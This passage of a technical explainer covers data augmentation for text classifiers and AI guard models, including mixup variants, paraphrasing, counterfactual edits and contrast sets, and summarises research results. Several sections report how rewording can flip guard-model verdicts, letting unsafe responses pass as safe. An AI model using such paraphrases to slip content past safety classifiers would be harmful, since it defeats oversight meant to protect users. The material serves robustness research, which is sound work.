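With $\beta = 0$, Local Mixup is ordinary mixup, and as $\beta$ grows, only close pairs matter. The gains on images were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 4.98% without mixing, 4.13% with mixup and 4.03% with Local Mixup. On pictures of clothes, it was 6.20% without mixing, 6.36% with mixup and 5.97% with Local Mixup. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Baena and colleagues chose $\beta$ by looking at test errors. They also tried banning distant pairs outright, which did no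 better than ordinary mixup. Some mixes of distant pairs seem to help by making the network less likely to fit its training data too closely, even if their labels are dubious.

In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) kept every pair and changed how strongly it was mixed. They proved that, under their assumptions, the chance of a wrong mixed label has a lower limit that rises with the distance between the two classes and is highest for even mixes. They also used a classifier trained without mixup to label 10,000 mixed images. The farther apart the two source images were, the less often the predicted label matched either source's label.

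Their method draws the weight for each pair from a Beta$(\tau,\tau)$ distribution, with $\tau$ above 1 for pairs closer than average and below 1 for more distant ones. Close pairs therefore tend to get even blends, while distant pairs mostly yield slightly altered copies of one seed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 73.5% without mixing and about 78.1% with either ordinary or distance-dependent mixing. The two kinds of mixing differed in calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. This error was 13.0 percentage points without mixing, 11.9 with ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.7 with the new method. Ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced it to 3.1, but accuracy was only 76.0%.

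If a guard model is well calibrated, about three in ten requests that score 0.3 are unsafe, which helps an operator choose a threshold. But calibration is averaged over test data, so a model tested mostly on easy requests could look well calibrated even if its scores are wrong near the decision boundary.

Distance is also harder to interpret for requests than for photographs. The bound of $(b-a)/2$ requires seeds that are close in severity, but a network may give two requests similar vectors because they share a topic. "My own front door" may then be close to "my neighbour's front door", although they are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. An even mix of the two is about a door whose owner is unclear. Under the policy, that request might be safe, unsafe or a reason to ask a question, so a label of 0.5 is only a guess.

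Another image experiment suggests that intrusion may be rarer than these remedies imply. In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023), Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues introduced MultiMix, which averages a whole batch of examples at once. For five mixing methods, including ordinary mixup, they measured the squared distance from each mix to the nearest real example of any class not in the mix. On CIFAR-100, the average was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five. They suggest that real data fills only a tiny part of a space with around a thousand dimensions, so mixes mostly fall into the gaps between classes.

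This is compatible with the damage that Sohn and colleagues found, because their datasets had at most 20 features, which left much less room for gaps. The evidence is also weaker than it may seem, because an average distance can hide a minority of mixes that land on another class, and a distance of 0.46 means little without knowing how far apart real examples of one class usually are. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) notes that a network may have arranged its classes badly, so mixing learned vectors does not guarantee that mixes avoid other classes either.

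A gap in a guard model's training data isn't reassuring. It may be a region where no request could fall, or it may be where a real request, such as the one about the jammed front door, belongs but hasn't been collected yet. Mixed examples that land in the gap contradict no known example, but they still determine how the classifier handles a real request that falls there.

### Turning mixed vectors back into sentences

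Until recently nobody could read a mixed text example, so claims about intrusion in text were mostly conjecture. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the KDD data-mining conference, presents a system that writes a sentence for each mixed vector. The system uses BERT, a small language model, as the classifier and Llama 3, a larger one, to write the sentences. A single-layer network called an adaptor converts BERT's sentence vectors into a form that Llama can take as input.

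In the first stage, BERT turns ordinary unlabelled sentences into vectors, and only the adaptor is trained, learning to convert the vectors so that Llama can reproduce the original sentences. In the second stage, BERT trains on the labelled task, which shifts its vectors, so the adaptor has to train again on the task's sentences. Training alternates between BERT and the adaptor until they are compatible. In the third stage, the system averages two of BERT's vectors and passes the average through the adaptor to Llama, which generates a sentence from it.

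The second stage matters most when labelled data is scarce. On a news-sorting task with one labelled example per class, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 56.4% when the researchers left that stage out.

They looked for intrusion in TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer they require, such as a place, a number or a description. They distinguish "inside" intrusion, where the new sentence belongs to one seed's class but its label is split between both, from "outside" intrusion, where the new sentence belongs to neither class. Three of their examples illustrate this.

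| Seeds | Weight on the first | Sentence produced | Actual type |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state where a battle took place (location); the word for a newborn kangaroo (entity) | 0.5 | asks for the name of a four-legged North American animal | entity, so inside |
| what the Milky Way is (description); the year of Mercury's discovery (number) | 0.5 | asks for the name of "this planet" | entity, so outside |
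| the state with a certain motto (location); Elvis Presley's age at death (number) | 0.9 | asks for the US Air Force's motto | description, so outside |

The last example is the most worrying, since a mix that is nine-tenths one seed should be fairly safe. The mixed sentence kept the motto but lost the state, which had made it a question about a place. A request about "my own front door" could lose "my own" in the same way.

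Kong and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check 100 randomly chosen sentences generated from TREC. For each sentence, it judged whether the mixed label fit and, if not, which single type did. Intrusion was more common when the mix was closer to even, but it also occurred at lopsided weights.

The audit probably overstates how often split labels are wrong for the vectors themselves. Llama learned to write natural sentences, and a natural question is usually a request for one kind of thing, so the writing step may turn an ambiguous vector into an unambiguous question. A judge that sees only the question will then mark the split label as wrong. Kong and colleagues inspected some cases by hand, but the audit relies on one model to evaluate text that another model generated.

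To fix this, they discard the averaged label and have a language model give each new sentence a single label from the task's list. The classifier did better with these labels than with averaged ones at every mixing weight they tested. A stronger labeller did not reliably improve results further. When GPT-4o replaced Llama as the labeller, accuracy on the news task with one example per class fell from 77.7% to 69.4%, although results with so few examples vary widely between runs.

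For a guard model with two labels, mixing a safe seed with an unsafe one could cause only "inside" intrusion, and relabelling would change every 0.5 to a 0 or a 1. Whether that helps depends on the labeller. For TREC, the labeller needed a short description of each type, such as places, cities, countries or regions for "location". Applying a policy on locks takes more judgement, and a labelling model that consistently mistakes apprentice locksmiths for burglars would add one-sided label errors in the region where they move the boundary.

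### Asking a language model to merge two sentences

A simpler way to get a readable mix is to give a language model both sentences and ask for one that combines them. Kong and colleagues included this method among their comparisons. Their prompt sets no mixing weight, so the developer cannot ask for a sentence that is 70% one seed. They tested it on AG News, a dataset of news items labelled as world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology. The figures are percentages of test items that the trained classifier sorted correctly.

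| Training data | 1 example per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | All 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 70.1 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Vector mixup | 76.4 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| Sentences merged by a language model | 57.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 90.3 |
| inversedMixup | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 89.7 |

With one example per class, vector mixup raised the score by 6.3 points and merged sentences lowered it by 12.6. With all the data, the four results are within 1.3 points of each other, and adding no mixed examples works better than two of the three methods. The gap between inversedMixup and vector mixup is also less reliable than it appears in the table, since it was statistically significant in only five of the nine small-data settings across three datasets. On AG News, it was significant only with five examples per class.

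The merged sentences probably failed because merging tends to keep the content of both examples. A sentence that combines a football result with a company's earnings is about both topics, so any single label for it is half wrong. GPT-4o wrote better merged sentences, but accuracy at one example per class was 63.3%, still below the result without added examples.

If a model merges "How does a lock work?" with "How do I get into my neighbour's home without anyone noticing?" for a safety dataset, the obvious result is a prompt containing both questions, which is as unsafe as the second one alone. Such examples could usefully teach a guard model to detect a harmful request placed beside a harmless one, but they are far from the policy boundary, so a developer who labels them "borderline" will have a large set of easy unsafe prompts.

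The dependence on dataset size seems likely to carry over to guard models, since it reflects how much the model has left to learn. A guard model trained on a million examples will probably gain little overall from mixup. A developer who has just added a clause about tenants and has ten labelled cases is closer to the small datasets on the left side of the table. The accuracy figures carry over less well, because none of them measures whether a boundary is in the right place. AG News and TREC test whether a classifier can recognise a topic or question type, and most of their items clearly belong to one class.

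### Toxic comments and abusive posts

Detecting harmful language is closer to what a guard model does, and ordinary mixup has helped little with it. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment by Marivate and Sefara in which mixup added about 0.2 points on AG News, 0.4 on tweet sentiment and nothing on hate speech.

A version that never mixes labels did much better. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) tried to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as treating a comment as harmless because it mentions men. They first train a small, weak classifier, expecting it to learn little besides the shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong should be the ones where the shortcuts fail. During the main training, they mix each example the weak classifier got right with a random example of the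 same label that it got wrong. The second example's weight is at most one half, and the label doesn't change. For instance, a harmless comment that mentions men takes on some features of a harmless comment that mentions women.

| Dataset and training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, ordinary training | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Toxic comments, same-label mixing | 84.7% | 73.9% |
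| Abusive tweets, ordinary training | 81.3% | 35.6% |
| Abusive tweets, same-label mixing | 78.8% | 61.2% |

Keeping the label avoids the problem in the severity case because no formula is needed to estimate where safe becomes unsafe. Intrusion can still occur between two seeds with the same label, as with the locksmith and the plants.

The weak classifier may also get an example wrong because the example is mislabeled, and mixing it with others then spreads the error. Korakakis and colleagues report that their method tolerates noisy data better than earlier methods against shortcuts. But it needs at least some examples that break the shortcut. The early HaloGuard dataset included translations of only harmful prompts, so it had no harmless Chinese text to mix in.

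## Paraphrasing existing examples

A reviewer can read a paraphrase and apply the policy to it, which isn't possible with an averaged vector. But paraphrasing saves labelling work only if nobody has to review each paraphrase, so developers usually give each one its seed's label. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), a study of emotion classification, gives the usual justification that rewording keeps a text's meaning while varying its words and sentence structure. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey, instead treats label preservation as a probability that differs between methods. It adds that a higher probability doesn't guarantee a better classifier. For example, randomly swapping or deleting words sometimes changes the correct label, yet it improved classifiers more than synonym replacement did.

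### When rewording changes the correct label

Near the policy boundary, a small change in wording can change the correct label.

| Seed and its label | Paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I break into my neighbour's shed?" (unsafe) | "How do I get into my neighbour's shed?" | The softer verb also suits someone who has agreed to feed the neighbour's rabbits. |
| "I'm training as a locksmith. How do I open this lock without its key?" (safe) | "How do I open this lock without its key?" | The context that settled the label is missing. |
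| "In general, how do burglars get past locks?" (safe) | "What steps does a burglar take to get past a lock?" | A request for an overview has become a request for instructions. |

Suppose the policy boundary is at 0.8 on the severity scale from the mixing example, and rewording shifts a request's severity by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. A safe seed at 0.6 is four standard deviations from the boundary, so almost none of its paraphrases cross it. The share that cross rises to 16% for a seed at 0.75 and 34% for a seed at 0.78. A paraphraser could therefore keep the correct label 99% of the time across a dataset of mostly easy requests and still mislabel a third of the examples made from seeds at 0.78.

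These shifts may also be one-sided. If the paraphraser always softens requests, unsafe seeds just above the boundary produce safe requests labelled "unsafe", and the opposite error never occurs. If a fifth of the safe examples in the contested region have the wrong label ($b = 0.2$, $a = 0$), the learned boundary moves from $p = 0.5$ to $0.3/0.8$, or about 0.38. The guard model then blocks requests that only four in ten informed people would call unsafe.

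Language models can soften text. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) deliberately did this to change the label, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite hateful posts as non-hateful ones with the same content. They collected more than 8,000 such pairs. If a model does this by accident while paraphrasing, it will produce a harmless post labelled "hateful". *ToxiGAN* (2026), which compares ways of adding toxic text to four datasets, warns that safety training may limit how toxic a language model's output can be. In its experiments, generation with models such as GPT-4 improved toxicity classifiers less consistently than two older methods, paraphrasing with a model called T5 and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back).

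### Testing six guard models with paraphrases

Paraphrases can also show whether a guard model reacts to wording alone. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used them to test six open guard models and then to train those models to be more consistent. The six were a large and a small version of each of Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They scored chatbot responses, not prompts, and a score of 1 meant safe.

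Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. It then paraphrased each response under an instruction to preserve the meaning and tone. Finally, it compared each paraphrase with the original and discarded the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning.

The label flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's label, here at a threshold of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three ranges of the original's score.

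| Guard model (billions of parameters) | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 (8) | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (1) | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8) | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2) | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

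High rates in the middle band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. The rates in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying. For half of the responses that the larger LLaMA Guard confidently classified as unsafe, it classified at least one rewording as safe. However, several of the percentages are simple fractions, such as five in six, so some of these bands may have held few responses.

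The flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases each response has. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, five paraphrases would give a flip rate of 23% and twenty would give 64%. Pinneri and Louizos do not say how many paraphrases each response had, so their rates can't be compared with those from another test or converted into a rate per paraphrase.

A flip isn't necessarily an error either. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models that receive retrieved documents along with the text they judge, points out that a flip rate ignores the true label. A flip may correct a wrong verdict, and if the paraphrase changed the meaning, both verdicts may be right. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still lets authorised people in, and LLaMA Guard's safety score rises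 from 0.21 to 0.90. In another, a sentence saying that people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country", and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. The paraphrase is a familiar xenophobic taunt, so a lower score seems reasonable.

### How good was the filter?

Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen as a filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs Qwen accepted as equivalent, 64% met the researchers' standard for equivalence, and it accepted 57% of all the pairs that met that standard. The researchers also report a precision above 90%, but only when Qwen was limited to pairs on which it was at least 98% confident. At that setting, it accepted 22 of the equivalent pairs, or 6.5%.

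The 64% probably makes the filter look worse than it was. Only about a quarter of the test pairs had the same meaning, while most sentences written as paraphrases probably do match the original's meaning. The filter wrongly accepted about 10% of the non-equivalent pairs. If four in five of Qwen's paraphrases kept their meaning and the same error rates applied, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would have kept their meaning.

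But the same error rates may not apply in the experiment, because the test used other people's sentences, while in the experiment Qwen was checking its own. If it treats "anyone" and "unauthorized" as equivalent when writing, it may do the same when checking. Using a different model for the filter would reduce this risk, as would having people read a sample of accepted paraphrases, especially those made from borderline seeds.

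The filter also checks whether two sentences mean the same thing, but training depends on whether they have the same label under the policy. A stronger model could compare the labels directly, but its answers may depend on how the developer words the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reworded a judge's rubric without changing its meaning. All four models in one comparison changed their verdicts significantly more often than in a baseline that measured their ordinary variation between runs. Without that baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge. Flip rates for guard models need the same control if the model's verdicts vary between runs on identical text.

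### Training towards a common score

To make the guard models more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give all versions of a response the same score. For $n$ versions with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a common target $\hat p$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

The target comes from the model's own scores, so the training needs no human labels, but it also gives the model no information about whether its verdicts are right. For example, a guard model that scored every response 0.9 would have a loss of zero.

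They compared three targets: the mean score, the median score, and one they call skew-aware. To set the skew-aware target, they convert each score to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and check whether the scores have a long tail. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If a few score much lower, it is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is about the 40th percentile.

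| Scores of five versions | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the first row, two high scores pull the mean over the threshold, so training on it would teach the model to call all five versions safe. The skew-aware target still labels them unsafe. In the second row, Pinneri and Louizos's method is the most permissive of the three, although they call it conservative. If the two low scores were correct, training would teach the model to ignore them.

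Training on the mean made the models very consistent. In the ambiguous band, the flip rate fell to an average of 14% for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones. This seems to be partly because scores drifted so far towards "safe" that some models no longer had any responses in the confidently unsafe band. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot responses with human safety labels, fell by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training on the median lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

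With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose for five of the six models and fell slightly for the smaller Granite Guardian, from 79.9% to 79.8%. The reported average gain of about 2.5% is relative to each model's starting accuracy, and equals about 1.6 percentage points. The larger LLaMA Guard rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Both ShieldGemma models improved but stayed below 50%, a poor result on a test with two possible answers.

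These gains are evidence that the method did more than push everything towards one label, since the human labels played no part in training. But the gains are in average accuracy and may not extend to contested cases.

### More flips among safe responses

Pinneri and Louizos report that their training reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58%. The average flip rate fell by about that much, from 36.1% to 14.9%, but this average weights the three bands equally, regardless of how many responses each band contains.

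Another weakness of the bands is that a model's own scores determine which responses fall into each. Temperature scaling, a standard method for correcting overconfidence, divides the log-odds by a constant. This moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change a verdict. Yet it reduced the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3% by moving responses between bands.

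Splitting the originals at the threshold avoids most of this problem. The table gives those rates for ordinary paraphrases, before and after skew-aware training. The last column covers four styles that the models hadn't seen in training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. For these styles, Pinneri and Louizos give rates only by band.

| Guard model | Unsafe originals, ordinary paraphrases | Safe originals, ordinary paraphrases | Confidently safe originals, new styles |
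|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 (8) | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (1) | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8) | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2) | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

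With ordinary paraphrases, flips became rarer among unsafe originals for all six models but more common among safe originals for five of them. If an operator's traffic is mostly harmless, the additional wrong blocks could outnumber the missed harms prevented, even if flips among safe originals rise only slightly.

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvement carries over to new styles. Their figures support this for confidently unsafe responses, where the flip rate fell for all six models. For confidently safe responses, the rate rose for both LLaMA Guard models and the larger Granite Guardian. Across all three bands, including the ambiguous one, 14 of the 18 rates fell and four rose. Training also changed which responses counted as confidently safe, so some of each change may come from responses moving between bands rather than from changes in the verdicts.

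The sentence about letting anyone in shows how greater consistency can cause a guard model to block a harmless sentence. After training, LLaMA Guard gives the original a score of 0.12 and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.44. The scores are closer together than before training, but the model now classifies a routine security instruction as unsafe.

### Counting seeds instead of sentences

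Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 100 seeds with 20 versions of each. If the model gets one version wrong, it will probably get many of the others wrong too, so the 2,000 results aren't independent. The usual correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $m$ the number of versions per seed and $\rho$ the correlation between results for versions of the same seed. With $\rho = 0.8$, the effective sample size is $2{,}000/(1+19\times0.8)$, or about 123. If the guard model's error rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for 2,000 independent examples.

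| Versions of each of 100 seeds | Effective sample size, $\rho = 0.8$ | Effective sample size, $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 119 | 278 |
| 20 | 123 | 417 |
| 100 | 125 | 481 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of seeds divided by $\rho$, however many versions the developer adds. With 100 seeds and $\rho = 0.8$, that limit is 125, so adding six new seeds with one version each increases the effective sample size more than adding 95 versions of every existing seed.

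A correlation of 0.8 is very high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2 in practice. Versions of one sentence are likely to have more in common than students in one seminar group, but the developer should estimate the correlation from test results. It will also change with training, because a guard model that has learned to treat all versions alike has a higher $\rho$. Paraphrases therefore add less to a test of that model.

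Even a low correlation between versions can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many versions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the formula to safety benchmarks built from templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. Kaur treats the formula as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly. The count is also misleading if versions of one seed appear in both training and test data. A component split prevents this overlap.

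The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the value of training data. But every paraphrase copies its seed's label, so a set paraphrased from 100 labelled seeds still contains only 100 decisions about the policy. Real data can be repetitive too. *PersonaHate* (2026) notes that much online hate speech comes from users with persistent attitudes and rhetorical habits, so a thousand posts by ten people contain less variety than their number suggests.

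### Do paraphrases beat repeating real examples?

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares paraphrasing with a method that adds no new sentences. The method averages the vectors of two examples from the same class, finds the real training example of that class closest to the average, and adds a copy of it. Both were tested on seven general text-classification datasets, none about safety. Paraphrases by Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly better results than the copies on one dataset, similar results on two and worse results on four.

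The gap was widest on a dataset of 28 emotions, some of them very rare. The average F1 across classes was 0.182 with no additions, 0.237 with paraphrases and 0.292 with copies. Even inserting random punctuation into existing sentences gave 0.284. Some of the gain over no additions may come from longer training, because every method doubled the data while the number of passes stayed at three. Longer training doesn't explain why copies did better than paraphrases, though. Inoshita attributes that difference to language models writing some examples that don't belong to the intended class, an error that copying can't introduce.

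The share of unique texts had almost no relation to F1. A broader vocabulary correlated with better results (0.51 on average within datasets), but language models may not use a broad vocabulary when they write harmful text. *Lessons Learned from Generation of Toxic Texts with LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 repeated a narrow range of insults. Systems for rewriting toxic text politely did significantly worse when trained only on this generated text than on human-annotated data.

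Paraphrases are more useful when seeds are scarce. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), they were the best of the newer methods based on language models and helped most clearly at 5 to 20 seeds per label. The developer with ten labelled cases about tenants is in that range, but with so few seeds, people can read every paraphrase and correct its label.

### Indifference to wording has a cost

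Training on paraphrases rewards a classifier for ignoring differences in wording, but some of those differences change the correct answer. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested the effect on a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then ran two attacks on the models. One searched for synonyms that wrongly changed a model's verdict. The other replaced a word with its antonym to count how often the verdict wrongly stayed the same.

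For BERT, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack's rate fell from 31% to 10%, and the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. The models had become less sensitive to changes in meaning as well as wording. A guard model with the same fault might treat "my own front door" and "my neighbour's front door" as the same request.

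This trade-off can be avoided. A milder form of training reduced the synonym attack's success rate to about 20% and left the antonym attack's almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues also trained models to place synonym versions close to the original and antonym versions far from it. For BERT, the antonym attack then succeeded about 35% of the time and the synonym attack about 26%, both lower than with ordinary training. They tried to include toxic comments too, but for almost every comment they could add toxic words without changing the classifier's prediction, which left no trade-off to measure.

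Paraphrases alone can't supply the contrast that the antonyms provided. On the severity scale, suppose all safe seeds score 0.3 or below, all unsafe seeds score 0.9 or above, and paraphrases stay within 0.05 of their seeds. A classifier that gets every example right could still have its boundary anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85. More paraphrases will make the classifier more consistent on either side of that gap, but only a labelled example inside the gap can narrow it further. Occasionally a paraphrase will drift that far. If it keeps its seed's label, it may put the boundary in the wrong place. If a person notices the drift and relabels the paraphrase, the new label adds a decision about the policy.

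## Editing an example across the line

A developer can deliberately place a labelled example inside that gap by editing an existing example just enough to change its label, which creates a counterfactual pair. For example, "How do I get into my neighbour's home without anyone noticing?" becomes safe if "my neighbour's" is changed to "my own", since a teenager out past curfew might ask that. Whoever makes the edit is also deciding how the policy should treat the new question.

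Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton developed the method on film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. Each edited review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and workers were to make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. An edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

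They then compared classifiers they had trained on 1,700 pairs with classifiers they had trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. They used two types of classifier, BERT and one that looked only at which words a review contained. The figures are percentages of reviews or tweets classified correctly.

| Classifier and training data | Ordinary film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
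|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, ordinary reviews | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Words only, pairs | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, ordinary reviews | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, pairs | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Training on the pairs lowered scores by a point or two on ordinary film reviews and raised them by two to six points on text from other sources. The large gain on edited reviews is less impressive, because those classifiers had trained on edits by the same pool of workers.

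### How a pair weakens a keyword

The words-only classifier had learned that "horror" signals a negative review. Workers had no reason to remove the word when they made a review positive, so it appeared in both reviews in the pair and stopped predicting the label.

The same arithmetic applies to a guard model. Suppose the word "bypass" occurs in 900 unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, so 90% of the prompts containing it are unsafe. A developer writes a safe twin for each of the 900 unsafe prompts, keeping the word. Now 900 of 1,900 prompts with "bypass" are unsafe, or 47%. If the dataset began with 5,000 prompts of each kind, 46% of all its prompts are now unsafe, so the word has almost no predictive value for the classifier.

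This works only for words that the edit leaves in place. If the developer makes prompts safe by deleting "bypass", the share stays at 90%. The words that change can become stronger clues. If every lock pair swaps "my neighbour's" for "my own", the guard model can learn that "neighbour" means danger, and it will refuse someone who has agreed to feed the neighbour's rabbits. The dataset also needs pairs that keep "neighbour" and change something else, such as whether the neighbour gave permission.

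Suppose 15% of the edits fail, leaving the meaning unsafe. The dataset then contains 135 unsafe prompts labelled "safe". The labelled share for "bypass" is still 47%, so counting words won't reveal the problem. These errors are all one-sided, and they lie close to the boundary. If the region around them holds another 315 unsafe prompts with correct labels, 30% of the unsafe prompts there have the wrong label. By the formula for one-sided errors, the learned boundary moves from $p = 0.5$ to $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. If the region held only 135 correctly labelled unsafe prompts instead of 315, the classifier would flag nothing there.

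Editing in only one direction can also make traces of editing predict the label. A BERT classifier distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. This did little harm in their data because workers edited in both directions. If a developer only turns unsafe prompts into safe ones, any trace of editing, such as a stock phrase about safety, predicts "safe".

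### Contrast sets

Pairs can test a classifier as well as train it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from a test example $x$ and define the local decision boundary around it as every nearby example with its correct label:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. A contrast set is a sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that its labels differ from that of $x$. In practice the researchers relied on experts to make small but meaningful changes instead of calculating distances.

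Their main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the classifier gets every example right, including the original. A guard model that blocks both "my own front door" and "my neighbour's front door" gets one of the two requests right, but its consistency on that pair is zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, none of them about safety. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it got every version of an example right in 39.0% of cases. The edited examples weren't much harder for people. Researchers who hadn't written the film-review edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. Across the four datasets that people tried,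 their largest drop was 6.8 points.

Several of their recommendations suit a human-labelled boundary set. The people who designed the dataset should write the edits, because they know which distinctions it is meant to test. They should list those distinctions first and record which one each edit targets, so they can count errors by type. They also shouldn't watch a classifier's output as they write, or the set will be skewed toward that classifier's weaknesses. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

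A poor score on a contrast set shows that the learned boundary is wrong somewhere near the tested examples, but a good score is weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because no set can include every possible neighbour of a request.

Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label, because a program usually has to be able to do the task already to identify where the label changes. Language models have improved since 2020, and many can now make such edits fluently, but the same problem remains for a policy they can't apply reliably.

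### Pairs against the same amount of ordinary data

Comparing a small dataset with the same dataset plus edited examples favours the edits, because the second dataset is larger. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) removed that advantage in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Like Chen and colleagues' synonym experiment, theirs used language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

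They trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 ordinary examples, the same 1,700 with about 6,600 human edits, and 8,300 ordinary examples. They then tested all three classifiers on other kinds of writing. Adding the edits improved performance just as much as adding the same number of ordinary examples.

On one test, the classifier trained with edits did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to a sentence, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning.

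Edited examples also repeat most of their seeds' wording. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the ordinary set of equal size contained 60,200. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one.

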